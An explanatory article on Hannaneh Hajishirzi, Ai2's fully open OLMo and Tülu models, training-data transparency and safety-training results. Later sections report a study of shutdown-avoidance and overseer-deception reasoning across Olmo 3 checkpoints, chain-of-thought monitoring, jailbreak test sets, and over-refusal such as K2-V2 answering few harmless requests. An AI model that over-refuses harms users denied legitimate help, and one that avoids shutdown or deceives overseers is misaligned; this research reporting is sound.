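# Hannaneh Hajishirzi on transparency, safety and the risks of openly released language models

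## Who is Hannaneh Hajishirzi, and what does she mean by an open model?

Hannaneh (Hanna) Hajishirzi is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. From 2018 to March 2026 she also worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014. There she and her university colleague Noah Smith ran the team behind OLMo, a family of language models, and Tülu, a set of methods and data for turning language models into assistants. Most companies that build powerful models either keep them on their own servers or publish only the finished product. Ai2 published its finished models along with the text they learned from, the code that trained them and copies saved partway through training. Hajishirzi and her colleagues argue that researchers need all of this to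 study a model properly. Open release also carries a risk, because anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

Hajishirzi grew up in Iran, earned her first degree at Sharif University of Technology and moved to the United States at 20 for a doctorate at the University of Illinois, according to a December 2024 profile in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. She joined the University of Washington in 2014 as a research professor in electrical engineering. In July 2018 the university's computer science department, the Allen School (2018), announced that she had joined its full-time faculty. By March 2026 Ai2 (2026) listed her as Senior Director of AI and co-lead of Olmo and Tulu, as the institute now spells them. Her husband, Ali Farhadi, was Ai2's chief executive from July 2023 to March 2026. Both have often spoken for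 the institute, but his remarks don't necessarily represent her views.

On her home page, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, she gives the goal of the OLMo project as "establishing the science of language modeling". She told GeekWire in 2024 that her team wanted to build new methods and to "inform many other researchers and companies about what new models should look like". GeekWire's reporter also wrote, without quoting her directly, that she believes the world deserves to know more about powerful models than big companies will reveal. Smith attributed her enthusiasm for openness to "simply her commitment to science".

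### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the OLMo 2 generation of models, which comes in three sizes, with about 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. Hajishirzi is one of the paper's roughly forty authors.

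Training begins with random weights, so the model's first predictions are useless. For each batch of text, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. This stage, called pretraining, used at least 90% of the computing that went into the OLMo 2 base models. The rest went to mid-training, in which Ai2 switched to better text and to mathematics material, much of it machine-written, to fix weaknesses left over from pretraining. For the smallest model, the team ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders, then averaged the three sets of weights.

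These stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a good one. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the OLMo 2 paper and now executive director of Trillium Labs, names three post-training methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026). In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference finetuning makes the answers a judge preferred more likely than those the judge rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answer and reward the model if it is right. Safety training, which teaches a model what to refuse, also happens mostly in post-training.

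During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each is a working model as it stood at that moment. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can find out roughly when a model learned a fact or an unwanted behavior, or go back to the middle of training and continue with different data. Neither is possible with the final weights alone. Few outsiders could recreate the checkpoints themselves, because training takes so much computation. The OLMo 2 paper gives a rule of thumb that the number of arithmetic operations is about six times the number of tokens times the number of weights. For the 32-billion-weight model, which was trained on some 6.6 trillion tokens, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

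### What an OLMo release contains

In a Harvard guest lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert sorts models by what outsiders can access. Users of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, can only send text to the developer's service and receive text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained weights. Lambert's examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. He reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. Ai2 calls these models "fully open", which is the safer term because companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean only the weights.

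The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Lambert describes a spectrum and cites Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company has released much but not all of the data. Still, the categories differ greatly in what a researcher can check, and OLMo 2 shows how much material goes into producing a set of finished weights.

The pretraining mix for OLMo 2 contains about 3.9 trillion tokens from roughly 3 billion documents. Web pages supply 3.71 trillion of those tokens, and most of the rest is computer code, academic papers and mathematics. Walsh and colleagues also give their filtering rules. They dropped code from projects with fewer than two stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. They dropped code files in which a single word made up more than 30% of the text, because they had found files full of numbers or encoded data. They also dropped documents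 with long runs of repetition, which could destabilise training. Anyone who suspects that one of these filters skewed the model can look at the rule, change it and train a small model on the resulting data.

Ai2 could release its full mix partly because much of this text came from collections that other groups had already published, such as DCLM for web pages and StarCoder for code.

A second data mix, for mid-training, contains about 840 billion tokens, from which the team drew smaller samples. Ai2 also released the training code, the training logs, the data-cleaning code, the evaluation suite and separate datasets for the stages of post-training. It put the code, data and recipes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence "wherever possible" and otherwise under the most permissive licence available.

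| Item | Closed model | Open-weight model | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Stay with the developer | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them, in three sizes |
| Model design | Developer's choice how much to reveal | Usually public, since users need it to run the model | Public, with reasons for the changes from earlier versions |
| Pretraining and mid-training data | Private | Usually private | Public, with sources and filtering rules |
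| Post-training data | Private | Usually private | Public, stage by stage |
| Training code and logs | Private | Usually private | Public |
| Checkpoints from during training | Private | Rarely public | Thousands |
| Evaluation | Developer reports scores; outsiders can test the service | Outsiders can run their own tests on the weights | Outsiders can also rerun Ai2's tests with its code |

Walsh and colleagues write that open-weight models are "only the *final* artifacts" of a long development process and cannot by themselves support many kinds of research. That seems right, though researchers with only the weights can still measure how a model behaves, look inside it while it runs, or retrain it for a new job. They can't tell from the weights what in training caused a behavior. If a model repeats a falsehood, for example, its weights will not show whether the falsehood was common in the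 training text or was introduced later. No one can read 3.9 trillion tokens, so publishing them helps only people with tools to search them, which Ai2 also built.

The fully open OLMo 2 models were weaker than the best systems of their time, though openness may not have been the cause. They matched open-weight models of similar size from Meta, Alibaba and Google on many English academic tests, and the post-trained versions were competitive with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Those were not the strongest systems even then, and the authors acknowledge that open models still trail the best ones.

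### Her answer to OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In a statement that GeekWire reported, Hajishirzi wrote that Ai2 was "excited" that OpenAI had joined the effort to release more "open source" models (the quotation marks around "open source" are hers). But she added that the release "brings into focus the unresolved debate over what constitutes meaningful openness in AI". She wrote that Ai2 wanted not only weights but also open data, transparent training methods, checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, and shared evaluations.

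OpenAI had disclosed a fair amount about the models. It described their architecture as a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and gave the number of layers, experts and parameters (another word for weights). It said only that the training data had a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

OpenAI also offered a kind of transparency that is not on Hajishirzi's list. Models of this sort write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI said it had avoided training that reasoning directly so that researchers could monitor it for signs of misuse or deception. It also put up $500,000 for a contest to find new safety problems. These measures help outsiders watch what a finished model does, but they don't replace what Hajishirzi was asking for, which was the means to find out how the model came to be that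 way. A safety researcher could use both kinds of help.

Explaining the release, she called it a "pivotal moment for the industry" to agree on deeper and more verifiable standards, and she linked innovation, public trust and competitiveness to transparency, reproducibility and wide access. In the passages GeekWire quoted, she did not discuss what a malicious user might do with an open model.

Hajishirzi issued the statement under her own name but worded its central sentence as the institute's position ("At Ai2, we believe"), and it is fair to treat it as a view she shares. The same applies, more loosely, to the papers she co-wrote, which have dozens of authors. Speaking for herself, she has mainly discussed science and access. The more detailed arguments about misuse, and about whether open release is worth its risks, come from co-written papers, Ai2, or colleagues such as Farhadi and Lambert.

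### The move to Microsoft

Hajishirzi's most recent public remark on openness appears to be from mid-March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose. Kari Briski of Nvidia quotes it in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. Hajishirzi told the audience that one might argue "progress in AI is getting limited into a few closed labs", but that academics, nonprofits and others also wanted to be part of that progress. She added that "all this progress already has happened by everything being open".

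The following week GeekWire reported that she was leaving Ai2 for Microsoft but would keep her chair at the university. She was to join the organisation led by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose Superintelligence team builds the company's own advanced models. Farhadi, who had announced his departure from Ai2 on 12 March, went too. So did the former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that handle images as well as text.

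By May at least ten people had made the same move, GeekWire found, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld and Pete Walsh. Those four are listed first on the OLMo 2 paper, and GeekWire said the departing group included the core of the OLMo effort. Smith stayed at Ai2.

Money seems to have been a major factor. When Farhadi resigned, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to ask whether philanthropic money was well spent on trying to keep pace with the technology giants. People with knowledge of the situation told the site that Ai2's main backer, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, was also switching from an annual budget for the whole institute to funding individual proposals. They expected it to favour practical applications over building open foundation models. The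 fund did not confirm that account. Its spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies. Ai2's plans for 2026 were already fully funded.

Hajishirzi appears to have made no public statement about openness since she changed jobs. Her silence and her new employer are weak evidence that she has changed her mind, particularly since people close to the events cite funding and computing power as reasons for the departures. Farhadi, who now heads the Superintelligence team, told GeekWire in August 2026 that he was still "a big advocate of open source". Microsoft has not released its frontier models openly, and GeekWire saw no sign that it would do so soon. It is not known whether Hajishirzi agrees with that policy.

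Ai2 says the work is continuing. In *Open by design*, published in May 2026, it announced that a new computing cluster was running. The cluster is part of a $152 million project led by Smith and funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Ai2 also said that Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo group, had returned as research lead of the Olmo team. It made an economic argument for openness as well. Ai2 estimates that up to 82% of a training effort can go into exploratory work rather than the final model, so if a lab publishes only the final model, or nothing, others have to repeat the experiments.

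Ai2 has continued to release its work in full without the people who led most of the earlier work. In October 2026 Ai2 (2026) published Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models. On 30 November it released five small language models, which *Introducing Olmicro* describes as fully open. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and come with checkpoints, code, logs and evaluation results, so that researchers with modest computers can study how abilities develop during training. A day later, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a research agent with 4 billion weights, also released with its code and data. All six models are far smaller than the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, so they do not yet show whether Ai2 can still release models in full at the larger scale that Hilf thought so hard for a nonprofit to afford.

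## Does publishing the training data help explain what a model does?

Hajishirzi made her case for open data in a 2024 interview with IBM staff writer Anabelle Nicoud in *Trustworthy AI*. She said companies reveal so little that the public has no real understanding of why models behave as they do, and "it all feels like magic". She wanted developers to explain, for example, that a model gives a certain answer because its training text contained certain patterns. She admitted that it is hard to connect a particular decision to particular data in a way the public can follow. Discussing public trust, she said of such explanations that "we're not there yet".

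Ai2 has built fast tools for finding training text that resembles a model's answer. Showing that the text produced the answer is much harder and takes experiments, which often require checkpoints as well as data.

### What is in the corpus

The first OLMo models were trained on Dolma, a corpus that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), including Hajishirzi, released with a long account of how they made it, in *Dolma*. The team cut about 200 terabytes of raw text down to 11, which left roughly 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. Web pages supply 81% of the tokens, and the rest come from code, Reddit posts, academic papers, public-domain books and encyclopedias.

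The documentation explains many choices, often with an experiment. To test a filter, the team trained one small model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compared their scores. They tested Reddit data the same way, comparing comments joined into threads with comments kept as separate documents. The separate documents gave better scores. If OLMo turned out to be bad at following long discussions, a researcher would know to look at that choice. Researchers use the term "data provenance" for this kind of record, which covers where the text came from, how the developers selected it and what they changed.

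A record of how the team built a corpus does not show what ended up in it. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), again with Hajishirzi as a co-author, presents software for examining a corpus's contents. The software can count features such as document lengths, web domains or duplicates across a whole corpus, and it can search an index for every document that contains a given phrase. The researchers ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. The work also exposed bugs in an early version of Dolma's duplicate removal.

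Hajishirzi told Nicoud that her team had doubted some of the scores that companies reported and wanted to be sure they didn't come from selective tests. A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. In one analysis, Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the questions from 82 standard tests. For fifteen of the tests, at least 5% of the questions appeared in one or more of the corpora, and RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. Anyone can run this check on a public corpus. With only a model's weights, a researcher can look for signs of memorisation but can't search the training data for the questions.

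### From an answer back to the training text

Hajishirzi had told Nicoud that demonstrations linking answers to data would be "really impactful". In April 2025 Ai2 released a tool that comes close to this. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool shows, within seconds, passages in the training data that contain the same words as a model's answer. Hajishirzi advised the project.

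In one of the paper's examples, OLMo writes that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", referring to the tower in Seattle. OLMoTrace then works through five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, somewhere in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the run, so long runs with rare words come out on top.
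3. For each run it fetches up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score that rewards words shared with the question and the answer.

The user sees the Space Needle sentence highlighted and can open a matching document to read the text around the match. For most pretraining documents, the user can also follow a link to the original web page.

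The search covers all 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest OLMo 2 model, or 4.6 trillion tokens as counted by OLMoTrace's tokenizer. It is fast because Ai2 sorted the corpus in advance into an index that lists every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The program can then look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, in about 40 steps for each section of the index. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, a search took 4.46 seconds on average.

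The documents it returns are often only loosely related to the answer. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade their relevance from 0 to 3, after checking that its grades broadly agreed with a human expert's. Top-ranked documents averaged 1.82, and 63% scored 2 or higher. The rest were off topic, too general or too thin to judge.

Even a relevant match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. OLMoTrace compares texts and doesn't examine the model's weights, so it would find the same passages if a person had typed the Space Needle sentence. The model may have learned the date from hundreds of pages that worded it differently, then produced a sentence common enough that somebody had already written it. A match also doesn't show that the sentence is true, because a popular mistake would match too. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the matching documents as causes of the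 answer, or even as supporting evidence for it.

OLMoTrace can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, which break the word-for-word match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than fifteen it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

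### Changing the data to test a cause

The direct way to find out whether a passage in the training data affected the model is to remove it and repeat a short stretch of training from a checkpoint. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this with two OLMo 2 models in *Rewriting History* (2025). Most of the team worked at universities, though Noah Smith also worked at Ai2.

The researchers took simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and found the checkpoint at which a model first began to answer each one correctly and kept doing so. They then went back one checkpoint and edited the batch of training text that came next. They replaced every document that mentioned both Paris and France with an unrelated one, and did the same for the other facts. Then they retrained the model on the edited batch and tested it again.

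Accuracy on those facts fell while accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the removed documents had helped the model learn those facts. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the team removed every document that mentioned *either* name, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the batch. Documents that mentioned both names were therefore only part of the cause. For example, a model could probably learn that the Space Needle dates from 1962 even if no page in the batch mentioned both.

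A second experiment came closer to testing how OLMoTrace ranks documents. The team used BM25 to find documents related to exam questions that the model had just learned to answer, then replaced those documents. On one set of questions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 85% to 47%, where guessing would score 27%. Shared words are therefore a useful clue to what a model learned from, but they miss much of it.

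All of this required more than open weights. The team also needed the training text in its original order, the early checkpoints, and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program saves so it can resume where it left off. Even then, repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different models, so the team ran each experiment several times.

Outside researchers have since traced broader abilities in Olmo 3, the next generation, to its training data. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* described work by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty on where the model's social reasoning comes from. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document shaped a given answer. Liu and colleagues had rejected that method because it required too much computation for trillions of tokens. Matlin and Chakraborty made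 it feasible by sampling 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents across 576 categories.

Answers to questions about people's feelings and intentions drew unusually heavily on literature, customer-support exchanges and other text full of dialogue. Answers to science and factual questions drew more on technical and explanatory writing. To test whether the link was causal, the pair made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its social-reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. With only open weights, they could have run the same calculation on other web text, but they could not have known whether the model had trained on it.

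Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, applied a similar idea to post-training. Preference finetuning had made Olmo 3 more capable but also more willing to comply with some harmful requests. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced part of the change to individual examples in which the "preferred" answer complied and the rejected one did not. Goodfire's researchers could then alter those examples and measure the effect. They also found that the model had become readier to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire needed the preference data to find the examples responsible for the rise in compliance, although someone could have measured the rise itself using only the weights from before and after finetuning.

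Ai2 wrote both accounts and has an interest in showing that people use its releases. Still, the accounts describe the kind of explanation Hajishirzi had in mind in 2024, and in both cases the researchers tested the explanation by intervening.

### Watching a behavior appear

Hajishirzi also told Nicoud that researchers were using OLMo's checkpoints to study how knowledge develops. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed factual knowledge through 40 checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model. For questions whose answer was a person's name, the right name was among the model's most likely candidates fairly early in training. After that, the model mostly had to learn to rank it first.

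The same method can be used to study behavior that worries safety researchers. One worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being shut down, gather resources and deceive their overseers. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason this way. They gave the same 76 tasks to sixteen checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

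After supervised finetuning, 25% of the answers showed such reasoning. The share rose to 38% after preference finetuning and peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the finished model. A researcher with only the finished weights would have seen only the 12%. With the supervised finetuning checkpoint as well, they would have seen what looked like steady improvement and missed the rise in between.

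The final drop is better supported than the height of the peak. With so few tasks, one answer changes the result by 1.3 percentage points, and a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The study needed only checkpoints, which were enough to show when the behavior changed but not which training examples changed it.

For other questions the data matters more. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), none of whom worked at Ai2, compared the politics of several models with that of their training text. They used language models to classify samples from each corpus and found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the web-based corpus behind Olmo 3. The ratio was 6.3 in Olmo 3's supervised finetuning data, although only about 3% of the finetuning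 documents were political. The researchers also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. On eight policy issues, the models' positions and those in their training data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Ceron and colleagues say that this doesn't establish cause. The pretraining corpora they studied also correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model's views would probably line up well even with a corpus it wasn't trained on. The study does suggest that the lean was there before post-training, because the Olmo 3 base model already took mostly the same sides as the finished assistant. Open weights would have been enough to measure the model's opinions, but comparing those opinions with its training text required access to that text.

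### What else becomes public

Anyone who publishes a corpus also publishes the personal, offensive and copyrighted text in it. Elazar and colleagues estimated that one widely used web corpus, mC4-en, contained about 200 million email addresses. Keeping such a corpus private doesn't fully protect the personal details in it, because models trained on it sometimes repeat them. But publishing the corpus lets people look for those details directly, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make them easier to find.

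Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma's web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They replaced each one with a placeholder in documents that had five or fewer, and dropped documents that had more. This affected about 0.02% of documents. They used simple text patterns, which can't recognise personal details such as a medical history, because more accurate detectors would have been too slow for so much text.

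The Dolma team compromised on filtering offensive text, and outsiders can now judge that decision. A strict filter generally produced better models in tests, but it would have removed 29% to 35% of the web text and left Dolma short of its target size. The team instead chose a lenient filter that removed 5.5% to 7.3%, and said they would use stricter filters in later versions.

Copyright is an even harder problem. The team left out Books3, a collection of pirated books at the center of several lawsuits, even though other developers had trained on it. They accepted that their web pages might include copyrighted work, and said no existing tool could reliably find it in a corpus that large. They also promised a way for people to request removal, but this doesn't remove copies others have already downloaded.

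Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, raised the problem at a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023. He said that the law "disincentivizes openness and transparency". Developers had no safe harbor, a set of rules that would protect them from liability if they followed it, and a developer who disclosed its data could appear to have broken the law when an author found their work there by accident. Farhadi argued that training on copyrighted material is at least fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and that courts should look for infringement only in a model's outputs.

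His point about incentives is strong. A company that hides its data is harder to sue than a nonprofit that posts it online. But Ai2 was arguing for a rule that would protect its own work. Authors whose books were used may take the opposite view, since disclosure is how they find out. Soldaini and colleagues described the law as largely undetermined when they released Dolma.

### Contributing data without showing it

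Some owners will never publish their data. A hospital, for example, can't post its patient records, even though they might be useful for training a medical model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which Hajishirzi also co-authored, proposes a way for such owners to contribute their data without publishing it.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses which "experts" process each token. Each data owner starts with the same public model and copies the parts that will become an expert. The owner trains the copy on private data, on its own computers, while the public model stays frozen beside it. The owner then hands over the trained expert, but not the data, along with a list of numbers that the router uses to identify text that suits the expert. Because all the experts were trained alongside the same public model, they can work together even though nobody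 trained them jointly. An owner who later withdraws permission can have the expert removed, which also removes the influence of its data.

Shi and colleagues combined a public model with experts for seven kinds of text, including news, code and academic papers. Across 31 tests, the combined model scored 41% better on average than the public model alone, in relative terms, and 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. However, the "private" data was mostly simulated. The news and creative writing, for example, came from a public web corpus. The Reddit posts came from Dolma. Reddit has restricted downloads of its data since 2023, which shows that access can change. The experiment shows that the method can work technically, but it provides less evidence about whether hospitals or publishers would take part.

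Keeping a dataset private removes most of the transparency described so far. Outsiders can't search it for leaked test questions, trace an answer to it with OLMoTrace, or edit its documents and retrain. A model with a truly private expert would not be fully open in Ai2's sense. Researchers could still switch the expert off and see how the answers change. This would give causal evidence, but only about the dataset as a whole.

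Privacy isn't guaranteed either, because an expert might memorise private text and repeat it. An owner can reduce that risk with differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. Shi and colleagues let each owner decide whether to use it.

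## What safety training did the Tülu and OLMo releases include, and how well did it work?

Hajishirzi argued for openness mainly on scientific grounds, but Ai2 also argued that open release would help make models safer. Its August 2024 statement, *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI*, treats safety as a technical problem that belongs in every stage of development, from choosing the data to testing the finished model. It also says that safety research should happen in the open, because outsiders can't find out what a closed model knows. Ai2 likens fixes built on top of closed models to "band-aids" that each patch one narrow behavior.

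That complaint is mostly about outsiders. A company's own safety staff can inspect its data and checkpoints, and Ai2 concedes in the statement that they do such work, though they document little of it. Ai2 issued the statement as an institution and did not quote Hajishirzi, but the plans in it concerned her team's models. The first research area it listed was making OLMo safer by adding safety data to post-training.

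### Teaching a model what to refuse

Safety training data pairs example prompts with the kind of answer a developer wants. The largest collection in Ai2's statement is WildJailbreak, with 262,000 training examples. Some of its prompts are plainly worded and others are worded to get around a model's safeguards, and both kinds include harmless and harmful requests. Ai2 produced part of this data by automated red-teaming, which uses software to look for weaknesses in those safeguards so that developers can correct them through training.

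WildGuard is a small language model that judges whether a user's request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. It came with WildGuardMix, a set of 92,000 labelled examples in 13 categories of risk. Developers can use WildGuard as a filter between a model and its users. The paper *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the tool, reports that it roughly matched or beat closed alternatives such as GPT-4 on all three judgments. The paper also warns that the tool sometimes makes mistakes, which can lead a filter built on it to let harmful material through.

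CoCoNot, the third resource, covers a wider range of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. They may be unsafe, leave out necessary information, require something the model can't do, have no settled answer, or treat the model as if it were a person.

Ai2's statement illustrates why the harmless examples matter with two prompts, "How do you kill the lights in this room?" and "How do you kill Casey in this room?" A crude safeguard that looks for the word "kill" would block both. A model trained only to refuse dangerous requests could learn to do the same, because refusing anything that contains "kill" would fit every example it had seen. That rule no longer fits if the training data also includes the question about the lights, with a helpful answer. Refusing harmless questions is called over-refusal, and a model that does it often is of little use, even if it is safe.

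### Tülu 3 with and without its safety data

Hajishirzi's post-training team used all three collections to train Tülu 3, a set of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) list 939,344 prompts for supervised finetuning. About 111,000 of them, or 12%, were for safety: 50,000 each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and nearly 11,000 from CoCoNot. Where the existing answers came from a weaker model, as in WildGuardMix, the team had OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o write new ones, so Tülu 3 learned about refusing partly from GPT-4o's answers.

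The team measured safety with six sets of prompts. HarmBench, for example, has 321 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar words. Several of the other sets disguise their harmful requests. The team used WildGuard to label each answer as a refusal or not, then averaged the percentage of correct responses over the six sets.

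To measure the effect of the safety data, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-weight model without it. The safety score after supervised finetuning fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other abilities hardly changed. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62.1 to 62.0, and the score on school mathematics problems rose from 76.2 to 76.9.

The best comparison for the finished 8-billion-weight model is Meta's assistant, since both started from the same base model. Tülu 3 scored 85.5 and Meta's assistant scored 75.2. At 70 billion weights the scores were 88.3 and 76.5, although Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 91.8. At 405 billion weights the advantage disappeared, with Tülu 3 at 86.7 and Meta's assistant at 86.8.

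The finished 8-billion-weight model was also less safe, by this measure, than it had been partway through post-training. Its score dropped from 93.1 after supervised finetuning to 87.2 after preference finetuning and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, which rewarded mathematics and precise instruction-following. Most of the drop came from disguised requests. On one set, called Do-Anything-Now, correct refusals fell from 88.3% to 62.0%. The XSTest score rose over the same stages, so the model had not generally lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

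For every other skill, the team set some tests aside and didn't look at the scores while developing the model. It had no such test for safety, a weakness in these results that the paper acknowledges. Two of the six prompt sets also came from the same projects as most of the safety training data, and WildGuard, Ai2's own judge, graded the answers. The team did remove training prompts that overlapped heavily with the tests, and Tülu 3 also led on HarmBench, which came from another group. But a model trained on Ai2's examples may still have had an advantage with Ai2's judge.

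### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 assistants with nearly the same recipe, this time on its own base models. Walsh and colleagues report that the 7-billion-weight OLMo assistant from April 2024 scored 49.3 for safety and its OLMo 2 successor scored 93.3.

The paper reported safety only as an average, which *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports on model tests, criticized. When *EvalCards* tried to fill in such a report for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, it could not tell how the model performed on specific risks, and it found no risk assessment and no process for reporting flaws. These are fair complaints about a project that stands for transparency. The averages also need some caution. Walsh and colleagues give the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 a safety score of 75.4, ten points below the figure in the Tülu 3 paper, so a small lead over a rival means little.

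*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Hajishirzi co-authored, covers the next generation of models and reports on safety in more detail. It gives results for each test and adds four safety tests that the team had not used during development. The two main versions of Olmo 3 are Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. The table shows average results on the original six tests, alongside the paper's results for Qwen models of similar size and type.

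| Model | After supervised finetuning | Finished model | Qwen model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.3 | 75.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 85.9 | 82.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 87.6 | 78.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 70.7 | 68.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 64.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

The Instruct models kept most of the safety of OLMo 2 while becoming far more capable. The 32-billion-parameter model also did well on StrongReject, one of the four new tests, which uses disguised harmful requests, scoring 91.7 against 86.9 for the Qwen model in the table. This is better evidence than any in the Tülu 3 paper, because the team had not tuned the model with that test in mind.

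The Think models were initially much weaker on safety. Safety prompts made up only about 4% of their supervised finetuning data, and the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. A smaller model derived from R1 scored 63.6 on the same six tests, so the Olmo models may have learned from R1's answers to comply with some requests they should refuse.

The first release of the 32-billion-weight Think model scored 68.8 on safety. For version 3.1, the team simply continued reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps, and the score unexpectedly rose to 83.6. The prompts for this stage covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no category for safety. Some safety prompts may have come in with the chat data, part of which the team took from the Tülu 3 mix, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. On the WildJailbreak test,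 the share of harmful requests the model refused rose from 26% to 72%, but the share of harmless ones it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

A high average safety score can hide a much worse trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. K2-V2, another fully open model, had the highest average, 88.5, in the comparison with the 32-billion-weight Think model. In the WildJailbreak test, it refused nearly every harmful request but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

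Outside researchers have since checked Olmo 3 with different tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished Instruct model 3.9% and the finished Think model 7.6%. On AILuminate, a second test, the rates were 35.4%, 9.8% and 15.3%. Post-training clearly helped, and the Think model was again less safe than the Instruct model. But the paper notes that the two versions had different training data, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference.

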